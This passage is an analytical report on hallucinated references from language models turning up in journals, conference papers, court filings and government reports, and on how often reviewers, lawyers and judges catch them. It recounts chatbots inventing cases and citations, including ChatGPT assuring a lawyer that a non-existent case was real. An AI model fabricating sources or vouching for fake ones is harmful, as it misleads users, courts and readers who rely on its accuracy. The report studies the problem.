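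In most of the affected papers, including 91% of those in the *Lancet* audit, one or two fabricated references appear among dozens of real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that papers in which at least half the references were unmatched had become only slightly more common. This seems at odds with unedited model output, where fabricated references cluster. The difference may arise because authors take only a few references from a chatbot or check most of what it gives them. It's also possible that reviewers notice when half a bibliography is invented but overlook a single bad entry, in which case published papers would show less clustering than submissions.

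### From preprint to journal

Learning what reviewers remove requires comparing the same papers before and after review. Zhao and colleagues made two before-and-after comparisons, but only one involves peer review.

arXiv's moderators screen papers with the help of software before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of all fabricated references got past the moderators, because they accept far more papers than they reject. Probably few of the other 21.2% were caught as fakes, since moderators don't audit reference lists and presumably rejected most of these papers for other faults.

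The second comparison, described in the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, follows bioRxiv preprints through to publication. Of 261,928 preprints, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had appeared in a journal or conference, and the team could obtain the full published text of 2,241. They checked whether each unmatched title was still in the published reference list, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

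This is an estimate, because the team doesn't know which of the unmatched references are fake. Instead, they assign each one a probability of being fake. If the unmatched rate has doubled since 2022, for example, that probability is one half. They then use a regression to separate how often fakes survive from how often ordinary matching errors do, treating all unmatched references from before ChatGPT as ordinary errors. The estimate depends on ordinary errors not having changed in character since then.

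### What 85% survival implies about a single reviewer

Suppose that reviewers are the only people who remove fakes, that each reviewer catches a given fake with probability *r*, and that they work independently. A fake survives *n* reviewers if all of them miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.853 gives

*r* = 1 − 0.853^(1/*n*).

On these assumptions, a typical reviewer catches 5.2% of fabricated references (*r*) if a paper has three reviewers, or 7.6% if it has two.

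Each of these assumptions could be wrong. Reviewers aren't the only people who remove references. Authors cut paragraphs, shorten bibliographies and sometimes notice a fake themselves when rereading their papers, and copy editors query entries they can't link to a record. Real references also disappear between a preprint and the journal version. If one reference in ten would have been removed without peer review, the reviewers together caught only about 5% of the remaining fakes, and each of three reviewers caught under 2%.

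The sample has the opposite effect because it contains only papers that were eventually published. If a journal rejects a paper because a reviewer spotted a fake, the paper may never be published, in which case the catch isn't counted. Suppose that for every 100 fakes in the published papers, there were another 50 in papers that journals rejected because a reviewer had spotted them. Reviewers would then have caught 65 out of 150, and *r* would be 17%.

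The figures in the supplement allow a more extreme version of this. Some 57% of the preprints with unmatched references had not appeared in print by December 2025. If all of them had failed because reviewers caught their fakes, and they held as many fakes each as the other preprints, the survival rate would drop to 37% and *r* would be 28%. This is far-fetched, since many of the preprints were still under review and others had only ordinary matching errors. A rejected paper can also come out in another journal with the fake removed, in which case the sample does record the catch.

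Reviewers may not be independent either. If some fakes are easy to spot and others nearly impossible, three reviewers will tend to catch the same ones. At the extreme, all three catch the same 14.7%.

| Assumption about the bioRxiv papers | Implied catch rate for each of three reviewers |
|---|---|
| One reference in ten would have dropped out anyway | 2% |
| Reviewers are the only filter and work independently | 5% |
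| Reviewers are the only filter and all catch the same fakes | 15% |
| Half as many fakes again were in papers rejected because of them | 17% |
| Every unpublished preprint failed because of its fakes | 28% |

A reviewer may also point out a fake that the authors then leave in. Sakai and colleagues complain that nobody outside a conference can tell whether authors made the corrections that reviewers asked for. The 85.3% is therefore good evidence that journals seldom remove fakes from the papers they go on to publish, but it is much weaker evidence about what reviewers notice, and the 5% is not a measured catch rate.

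### The missing count of caught fakes

To calculate the share of fabricated references that reviewers catch, we need to know how many they flagged and how many they missed. Audits of published papers give only part of the second number, because they leave out fabricated references that reviewers missed in papers they rejected for other reasons. The number that reach publication can also rise without reviewers getting worse at catching them. If submissions contain ten times as many fabricated references as before and reviewers catch the same share, ten times as many will get through.

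The programme chairs of ACL 2026 wrote in *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* that reviewers had identified many non-existent references, and that the conference had rejected those submissions. The chairs then ran software on the final versions of the accepted papers and had senior reviewers confirm what it flagged. More than 100 papers still cited works that don't exist. The statement doesn't give the number of papers reviewers had already caught, so press coverage of the 100 can't show what share they caught. It would be about 9% of the known cases if they had caught 10 papers, and about 90% if they had caught 900.

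The available figures on submissions are all flawed. Sakai and colleagues compared accepted papers with preprints whose authors had agreed to make them public during review. In the reviewing round for EMNLP 2025, 24.3% of the public preprints had a reference that the software couldn't match, compared with 18.8% of the papers the conference published. They think this suggests that review filters out some affected papers. But the gap was much wider in the round for EMNLP 2024, 29.4% against 15.0%, even though they confirmed fabricated references in only 11 papers at that conference. Only a tenth of the flagged published papers contained a fabricated reference, so the gap may exist mostly because weak papers have untidy bibliographies.

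Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill infer that publishers catch a large proportion before publication. Some journals do catch fake references. For example, Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them, after using plagiarism software to find suspicious entries and checking those by hand. But she was screening as an editor with software, so her example doesn't show what peer reviewers catch. The tenfold difference also comes from different sets of papers and is based on flags, many of which turn out to be false alarms.

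A tenfold drop and 85% survival can both be true, because papers with fabricated references are often poor in other ways and reviewers reject them without looking up any references. The ICLR scan fits this explanation, since 45 of the 50 affected submissions had an average rating below 5 out of 10. Esau and colleagues stress that some averaged 8, but only two did. Peer review may well keep many fabricated references out of print because it rejects bad papers. That doesn't help when the fabricated reference is in a good paper, or when the reviewer's job is to judge the references.

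The data for a proper estimate may already exist. The estimate would require the version of each submission that reviewers received, a reliable check of its references, and the text of the reviews, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, including those of papers it rejects. Esau and colleagues write that three to five reviewers had read each of the 50 papers and that "most" of them missed the fakes, which implies that some caught them. Counting how many of those 150 to 250 reviews mention the fake would give a first direct figure. That figure would be a minimum, because a reviewer can report a problem privately to the organisers, and it would cover only fakes that GPTZero's software found.

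### Should one fabricated reference sink a paper?

Conferences and journals disagree about what to do when they find a fake. ACL's chairs withdrew acceptance from the roughly 100 affected papers, saying that including a non-existent reference breaks the association's ethics policy whether a person or a model wrote it. After meeting with the association's executive, they added that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Johnston goes further and bars authors from submitting the same work to the journal again. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who found an invented version of one of his own papers in a dental journal, compared a paper with hallucinated citations to a plane with missing bolts.

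Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the fullest argument for strictness in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (the title is sarcastic). She asks what a conference would do if it found invented experimental results. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so she considers an invented reference to be invented evidence, regardless of how many there are or whether the main result still holds. Machine learning researchers know that models make up references, so in her view those who don't allow time to check have decided that accuracy isn't a priority. She also argues that a lenient conference encourages others to take the same chance.

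The NeurIPS board took the opposing view in its response to GPTZero's list, saying that the content of the papers was "not necessarily invalidated". It gave the example of an author who asks a model to turn a partial description of a real paper into a formatted reference. In a similar case that Jessica knows of, a friend rushing to meet a deadline gave a model a correct bibliography to reformat, and the model added a non-existent paper with the friend listed as an author.

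Sakai and colleagues also oppose immediate penalties, because authors can pick up a fake reference without using a chatbot. They found a Google Scholar entry for an ACL 2024 paper that does not exist. Anyone who copied that entry would have a fabricated reference from a source that most researchers trust. Sakai and colleagues recommend corrections, and tools that authors can use to check their references before submitting. Their paper was published in the ACL 2026 proceedings, from which the chairs removed the 100 other papers.

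Part of this disagreement disappears once the two sides use the same definition. Jessica counts a reference as hallucinated only if an ordinary reader can't work out in a reasonable time which paper the author meant. Under that definition, the wrong AugMix title and a missing co-author don't count, but the phantom paper in Google Scholar does. In that case the strict side has the stronger argument about fault. Wherever the entry came from, nobody on the author's team could have opened the paper, because it doesn't exist. Sakai and colleagues concede this, but disagree with the strict side about whether it deserves a rejection or a correction.

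The formatting cases are harder, since the author may have read the right paper and just not proofread the reference. An editor could ask which work the author meant, but an author who never had a source in mind can find a plausible one afterwards, and the editor would struggle to tell. The role of the reference matters too. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, propose treating fabricated references as misconduct when they serve as data, as in a review article whose conclusions rest on the papers it cites. Sage and Taylor & Francis already make a similar distinction, and may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Springer Nature withdraws any submission found to contain hallucinated references.

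A strict rule would also affect some researchers more than others. According to Zhao and colleagues, last authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers, and about a third had published none. Inexperience doesn't excuse fabricated references, but a rejection harms a doctoral student more than a professor.

Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, thinks both sides take long bibliographies too seriously. A colleague had called hallucinated references "very much typos", which he takes as a sign that many citations are there for show. He would have conferences ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim, and points out that Einstein's paper on special relativity has none. Shorter lists would be easier to check, but a fake could still do harm because the argument would depend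 more on each remaining reference.

Penalties also deter people only if someone finds the fabricated citations. In 2025, NeurIPS already treated hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection and instructed reviewers to flag them, yet GPTZero found at least 100 in the accepted papers. ACL could enforce its rule only because the chairs ran software on every accepted paper after peer review.

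## How did invented sources get past lawyers, judges and consultants?

Invented cases have turned up in briefs from large law firms, in a prosecutor's decision about a child and in a judge's own order, although courts ought to catch fabricated references more often than journals do. A lawyer who finds an invented case in an opponent's brief can use it to discredit the whole argument, whereas a peer reviewer gains nothing by looking up a reference.

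### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known case began in a New York federal court in 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Six of the decisions it supplied did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

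Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. The lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes.

Castel penalised the lawyers $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts have begun quoting that line to other lawyers. Castel imposed the penalty largely for what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, notes that he based the finding of bad faith on "conscious avoidance" and on false statements to the court.

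### Several lawyers and no check

Larger teams have made the same mistake. In Lacey v. State Farm, a 2025 insurance dispute in California, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, a large international firm, who turned it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

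Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, found the fakes. He wrote that the cited authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he looked them up to learn more. He asked K&L Gates about two of them. The firm sent a new version without those two, but it still contained several other AI-generated errors. Wilner ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

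Extra signatures offer little protection if each lawyer assumes that another has checked the sources. In Lexos v. Overstock (2026), the federal district court in Kansas found that all five lawyers for one side had broken the rules by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, describes three more cases from 2025 in which fabricated material passed from one person to another.

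| Case | Who supplied the fake | Who let it through unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Garner v. Kadince, Utah | An unlicensed law clerk using ChatGPT | The firm's lawyers |
| Versant Funding v. Teras, Florida | A lawyer using AI for legal work for the first time | The local lawyer who also signed |
| Keaau Development v. Lawrence, Hawaii | A lawyer hired by the day | The lawyer who had delegated the brief |

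Lawyers from elsewhere often need a local lawyer to file for them, and that lawyer may see the brief only at the end. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer received the filing at the last minute. The judge found all three lawyers at fault but fined only the other two. These lawyers did not work independently, so a brief with three signatures may have been checked only once or not at all.

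### Corrections that left the errors in place

Some lawyers have failed to remove the errors even after their opponents listed them. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, had six attorneys on a lawsuit against Nevada brothels. They worked with a local lawyer who used AI to help write a motion asking the judge to reconsider a ruling. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's order. The local lawyer and one of the NCOSE attorneys said NCOSE's team was supposed to double-check the citations.

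The defendant, Bistro, pointed out in its response that some of the sources did not exist and that others did not support the argument. NCOSE's attorneys then reviewed a draft reply without having read the response. The reply dismissed Bistro's complaints as quibbling and contained misquotations, which Bistro also pointed out.

About a month later, an NCOSE attorney drafted an amended motion. It still cited a case called Cross, which does not exist, and a real case called Marcum for a point that Marcum does not address. Both citations supported the central argument, that a contract signed under threat is void under Nevada law. The plaintiff's new local lawyer later admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support that argument. A reader who trusted the fake citation would therefore also have got the law wrong. Gordon struck the filings and ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to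 pay Bistro's legal fees.

Richards, Layton & Finger, one of Delaware's leading law firms, filed a brief on 22 January 2026 in a Delaware dispute over the payment of legal fees. Five days later, the other side exposed invented citations, quotations and legal propositions in it. According to Judge Lori Will's July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted using an AI tool to revise it, attributed the missed errors to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version the next day.

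The correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the sentences. For example, the brief still cited a 2002 decision, Perconti v. Thornton Oil, for the principle that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have personal finances aligned with it. The citation is unsupported because Perconti, though a real case, concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

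The lawyer insisted the authorities were real and complained that the other side should have raised the errors privately first. Will replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" about false citations. According to Vaquill, a federal court in Oregon had already called a similar edit a cover-up in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025).

According to Will's final November opinion, as described in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. Ignorance of the technology therefore cannot explain the lapse. He had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. Will fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

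### A prosecutor's record and a judge's order

In England, a citation to a nonexistent case went unnoticed for months in a document the defence had not seen. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record referred three times to a nonexistent 2024 judgment, R v J. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the record stayed inside the CPS until the boy's lawyers received it on 7 October. They had discovered the problem by 15 October, when the prosecutor signed a statement calling the citation an error.

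She explained that she had meant R v JTB, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that the legal points she had drawn from R v J were not in R v JTB either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. They asked whether the principles in her record were wrong in law and decided that they were not. The judges could check this against the real law, but a client or manager who reads only the record usually can't.

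An earlier CPS case is more worrying because the fakes went before a judge. The service was opposing two appeals against extradition to Romania, and its written grounds cited two non-existent authorities. According to Legal Futures, a junior barrister carried them over into a second document. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) notes that nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed. They were discovered only before the full hearing.

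A judge in Georgia went further and signed an order that relied on two invented cases. The husband's lawyer in this divorce dispute, Shahid v. Esaam, had drafted the order, as the winning side often does in American trial courts, and the judge presumably took the draft on trust. The wife's lawyers exposed the fakes on appeal. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, noting that 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief were also bogus.

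Judges' staff have also introduced errors. In October 2025, federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate told a Senate committee chairman that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to help draft rulings that the judges later withdrew. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. The lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes, which included quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions.

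### Reports for governments

Government reports have no opposing side to check their sources. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

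Deloitte issued a revised version in October and refunded part of its fee. The new version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and listed 127 references, down from 141. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte's reviewers and the client had both accepted the original. Rudge had an advantage over most readers because he knew the supposed author's work.

Two months earlier, the US government had published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, written by a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Reporters at the news site NOTUS looked up its more than 500 references, contacted some of the listed authors, and found that seven of the cited works did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as its lead author, said she had not written it.

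NOTUS published its findings a week after the report came out. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the references. It's unclear who, if anyone, had checked them before publication. The reporters were able to check them with a search and an email, without Rudge's specialist knowledge.

### When nobody knows where a fake came from

A fabricated reference does not prove that somebody used a language model. In State v. Smith, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted checking too little and could not explain how the cases had got there, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary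 counsel, without deciding where the fake cases came from.

Her denial covers the writing but not necessarily the research, so it could be accurate even if a model produced the citations. Bot Mutiny reports that in R v J, the *Guardian* understood that the fake came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Someone who copies a citation from such an answer may not think of it as using AI. It's also possible that no model was involved.

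The court did not need to know where the citations came from, since lawyers must verify them either way. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, the other side did blame AI for many non-existent or inaccurate citations. The Nebraska Supreme Court struck the whole brief containing them and dismissed the appeal.

The origin matters more for statistics. One tracker of AI failures listed State v. Smith as an AI incident although its own rules exclude cases of unknown origin. Charlotin's database also relies heavily on inference. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. The AI tool is listed as "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in 145, and only 117 name a tool. ChatGPT is the most common, but 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers.

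### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks notes. In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 entries for the United States, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The rest mostly involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges.

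An analysis of the database as it stood in October 2025, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Most American law firms are small, so this doesn't show that lawyers at small firms are more careless. Large firms may also have more staff to catch a fake before filing.

None of these figures is a catch rate. Charlotin includes a case only if a judge or tribunal has discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, so almost every entry begins with somebody noticing a problem. If both sides and the judge miss a fake, there is no entry. The database also leaves out many fakes that people did catch, because an opponent may raise them privately or a judge may ignore a bad citation and decide the case on other grounds. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026)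 is a similar list of suspected and confirmed cases in Britain. Lee told the *Guardian* that it may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts never publish their decisions.

To measure a catch rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of filings, look up every citation, and read the rest of each case file to see which fakes anyone had flagged. Court records make this possible in principle.

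The trend over time is hard to read for the same reason. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the latest figures are incomplete. Between 10 October and 23 November the total grew by 150, from 2,184 to 2,334. At most 117 of those can be fourth-quarter decisions, so Charlotin added at least 33 older cases late, and more will probably follow. At the pace so far, the fourth quarter would still end at about 200, well below the third, so it would take many late additions to cancel the decline.

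Judges may also have stopped discussing every fake citation now that fakes are familiar. A decision can also come long after the filing, almost ten months in Leiske v. Kidd, so part of this autumn's count reflects what lawyers filed last winter.

### Why an opponent is a better checker than a reviewer

Opposing lawyers who check citations can find fakes quickly. It took two weeks in Mata v. Avianca, five days in Leiske v. Kidd and at most eight days in the R v J case once the boy's lawyers had the record. Somebody found the fakes in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often opponents miss them. Peer reviewers also typically have weeks with a paper, yet journals seldom remove fakes from the papers they publish.

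The opponent's motive is part of the explanation, but a legal citation is also easier to check than a scholarly one because it normally gives the volume and page where the decision appears. In Keaau Development v. Lawrence, the brief cited "Greenspan v. Greenspan" with locations in two series of law reports. According to Charlotin, the court found other real cases at both locations. This is the legal equivalent of a hijacked DOI, and anyone who opened either volume would have seen the mismatch.

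Commercial legal databases hold nearly all published American decisions, so a failed search is strong evidence that a case doesn't exist, and much stronger than a failed search for a scholarly paper. Hicks explains that the non-profit Free Law Project offers software developers a free lookup service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Unpublished rulings and recent lower-court decisions are harder to find, and the service checks only whether a cited case exists.

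Briefs also tend to have fewer citations than academic papers. The one in Lacey v. State Farm had 27, about half as many as the average biomedical paper. Opposing lawyers also have good reason to do the support check, because showing that a real case does not help the other side is ordinary legal work. Bistro's lawyers did both checks on the NCOSE motion.

The advantage disappears when no capable opponent reads the document. Nobody outside the CPS could look up R v J for over five months, and the Deloitte and MAHA reports had no opponent before publication. An opponent without a lawyer may lack both the access and the training to check. The database probably misses many fakes that lawyers file against self-represented people, and includes fakes filed by self-represented people more often, because a lawyer on the other side is there to notice them. That would make self-represented people look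 responsible for a larger share of the problem than they are.

Judges are a weaker check. Some find fakes themselves, as Wilner did, but in Garner v. Kadince the Utah court warned that judges can't verify every citation and have to trust lawyers to do it. Once a court has exposed an invented case, later researchers are less likely to copy it from the opinion, because both of the main American legal research platforms now put a warning on decisions that mention hallucinated authority, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

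### Do verification rules work?

On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, announced a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can penalize a violation by refusing to consider the affected argument, striking the document, or deciding the appeal against the party. It can also impose a fine or make the party pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

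No good evidence yet shows that such rules reduce the number of fakes, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. American lawyers already certify their filings by signing them. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a signature means that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. FDLI's *Park v. Kim* describes a federal appeals court ruling that this requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they cite. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca and Leiske v. Kidd signed their filings under this rule or a state equivalent. The CPS also had a policy requiring human checks for accuracy, but the fakes in R v J still got through.

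Nobody knows how many fakes the policies stopped, so these failures don't prove them useless. The Tenth Circuit's version may also do more than Rule 11. It gives people without legal training, who account for most of the known cases, exact instructions on what to check. Lawyers also risk losing the argument, or the whole appeal, which should worry them more than the usual fine. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median of those was $3,000.

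Penalties also depend heavily on what a lawyer does after getting caught. In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly, but gives them less reason to check their citations before filing.

Courts disagree about whether everyone should have to certify. The Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a general rule on AI, according to Vaquill. Other courts have required certificates only from people who had already filed fakes. The Ninth Circuit required certificates from one firm for two years, and the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) ordered a litigant in An v. Archblock to include one in every future filing.

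Researchers could test whether the Tenth Circuit's certification rule helps by checking every citation in a random sample of briefs filed there before and after January 2027, and doing the same for an appeals court without such a rule. Counting sanctions would not show this, because the rule gives opponents a new ground for complaint and reported fakes could rise even while the true number falls.

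## Do reviewers miss fakes because they cannot tell, or because they do not look?

Making lawyers certify their citations, or telling conference reviewers to watch for invented references, can reduce the number of fakes only if people who check a citation usually find out whether it is real. More time, clearer instructions or a better incentive should help if reviewers miss fakes because they never look them up, but would achieve much less if experts can study a reference and still not know whether it is fake.

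Both explanations fit into one formula. Suppose a reviewer looks up a share *l* of the references and recognises a share *k* of the fakes among them. Of the fakes that the reviewer doesn't look up, a share *g* gives itself away on the page. The catch rate is then

*r* = *lk* + (1 − *l*)*g*.

The bioRxiv preprints suggested a catch rate of very roughly 5% per reviewer. A reviewer who looks up one reference in twenty and never makes a mistake would have that catch rate (*l* = 0.05, *k* = 1, *g* = 0). So would a reviewer who looks up no references but spots one fake in twenty by reading every entry closely (*l* = 0, *g* = 0.05). The same number of fakes would be published in either case, so audits of published papers can't settle the question.

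### Judging a reference on sight

There appears to be no published experiment in which experts sorted real references from fabricated ones, with or without a search engine. Researchers still often state the answer as fact. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), an audit that found 38 citations to non-existent works in the proceedings of four 2025 conferences, says that reviewers "cannot reliably detect such errors by inspection alone". Xu and colleagues write much the same about researchers in general. The claim is plausible, but the experimental support for it comes from other kinds of text.

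The closest experiment is by Abani, Volk and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*. They gave 13 board-certified specialists three pairs of texts, each with one text by a neurologist and one by ChatGPT. The specialists first read only the abstracts and picked the one they thought came from ChatGPT, or said they weren't sure. They then read the introductions and reference lists and answered again. Abani and colleagues asked them not to use the internet or books.

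| Topic | Assumed familiarity | Correct from the abstract | Correct after the introduction and references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs that detect the COVID-19 virus by scent | Low | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Cannabinoid receptors | Moderate | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| A form of meningitis in dogs | High | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Across the three topics, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 72%. At least one specialist picked a ChatGPT text only because the names Davis, Johnson and Smith in its references looked generic, but found those references hard to assess because the topic was outside their field. The introductions and references arrived together, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed to the rise.

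The task was also far easier than finding one fake in a real bibliography. Abani and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for 15 fictitious references, so the specialists were comparing an entirely invented list with a genuine one.

Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, gives a rough estimate of how well someone with this ability could spot a single fake. The model assumes that every item arouses some suspicion and that fakes arouse more on average. Choosing correctly between two lists 72% of the time requires a gap in suspicion of about 0.8 standard deviations. If 15 references each contributed equal, independent evidence to that gap, one fake would differ from one real reference by only 0.8/√15, or about 0.2. A reader with a false alarm rate of 5% would then catch about 8% of fakes. If all 15 shared a single giveaway, such as bland surnames, the catch rate could reach 20%.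 These estimates are biased upward by crediting the references with everything the introductions revealed, and downward by counting every "not sure" as wrong.

*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how often reviewers catch fakes and how often they wrongly flag real work, but it tested abstracts rather than citations. Four members of the research team each read 25 abstracts, knowing that some came from ChatGPT. They caught 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). If only 1% of abstracts were generated, about 5% of flags raised at these rates would be correct.

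Both models and some readers have improved since then. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports experiments with 60 articles each, half of them AI-generated. Non-experts did about as well as chance, while five expert annotators were highly accurate. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written from human-written news, but those who reported more expertise in the subject judged more accurately.

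This kind of skill probably doesn't carry over to references. An article gives the reader hundreds of words to search for stock phrases, while a reference has perhaps 20 words in a fixed format, and a correct one looks the same whether a person or a model typed it. Often the page doesn't contain the information a reader would need to spot a fake.

### Planted errors in manuscripts

Researchers have better evidence on how well reviewers find other faults. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. Reviewers who didn't know they were in a study did about as well as the rest.

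For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups of reviewers received training, which had only a small effect.

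Reviewers in these trials reported between a quarter and a third of the major faults, even though a specialist could in principle find every one by reading the paper. They would probably do no better on a fabricated reference that looks perfect. Some may have noticed more than they reported, since a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may see no point in listing the others. But that doesn't explain why the reviewers in the *BMJ* trial who didn't recommend rejection found even fewer errors.

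One study may have tested fabricated references directly. In 1998, William Baxt led a project in which the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had 203 reviewers assess a fictitious manuscript full of errors. Spencer (2013), a medical student writing for a general medical website, reports in *The problem with peer review in scientific publishing* that the minor errors included fabricated references. Spencer adds that most reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, but gives no figure for the references. Even if the original data contain one, a low catch rate would be weak evidence about reviewers now, because looking up an article took more effort in 1998.

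Training and reminders seem to have little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results. This may help explain why fake citations got through at NeurIPS in 2025 even though the conference had told reviewers to flag them.

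### What reviewers say they do

The main evidence that reviewers don't look comes from a survey by Xu and colleagues. They received 94 valid responses from computer science researchers, but only 30 people answered the questions about reviewing.

| Question | Answers from 30 reviewers |
|---|---|
| Do you check the reference section? | Carefully 7, skimming 18, no 5 |
| Have you clicked a DOI link to verify that a paper exists? | Frequently 2, occasionally 13, rarely 9, never 6 |
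| Have you ever suspected fake references in a submission? | Yes 6, no 24 |

In the survey, 76.7% of the reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. They could also select what they look for in a bibliography. Missing related work got 28 votes and the existence of the cited papers got only 10, so most reviewers apparently read a reference list to see what was left out.

Xu and colleagues surveyed only 30 people, so even with a random sample, the 95% interval around 76.7% would run from 59% to 88%. They recruited through social media and by emailing 300 authors and members of conference committees, and people who care about citations were probably more likely to respond. People also tend to exaggerate their diligence. Given both biases, thorough checking is probably even rarer than the survey indicates.

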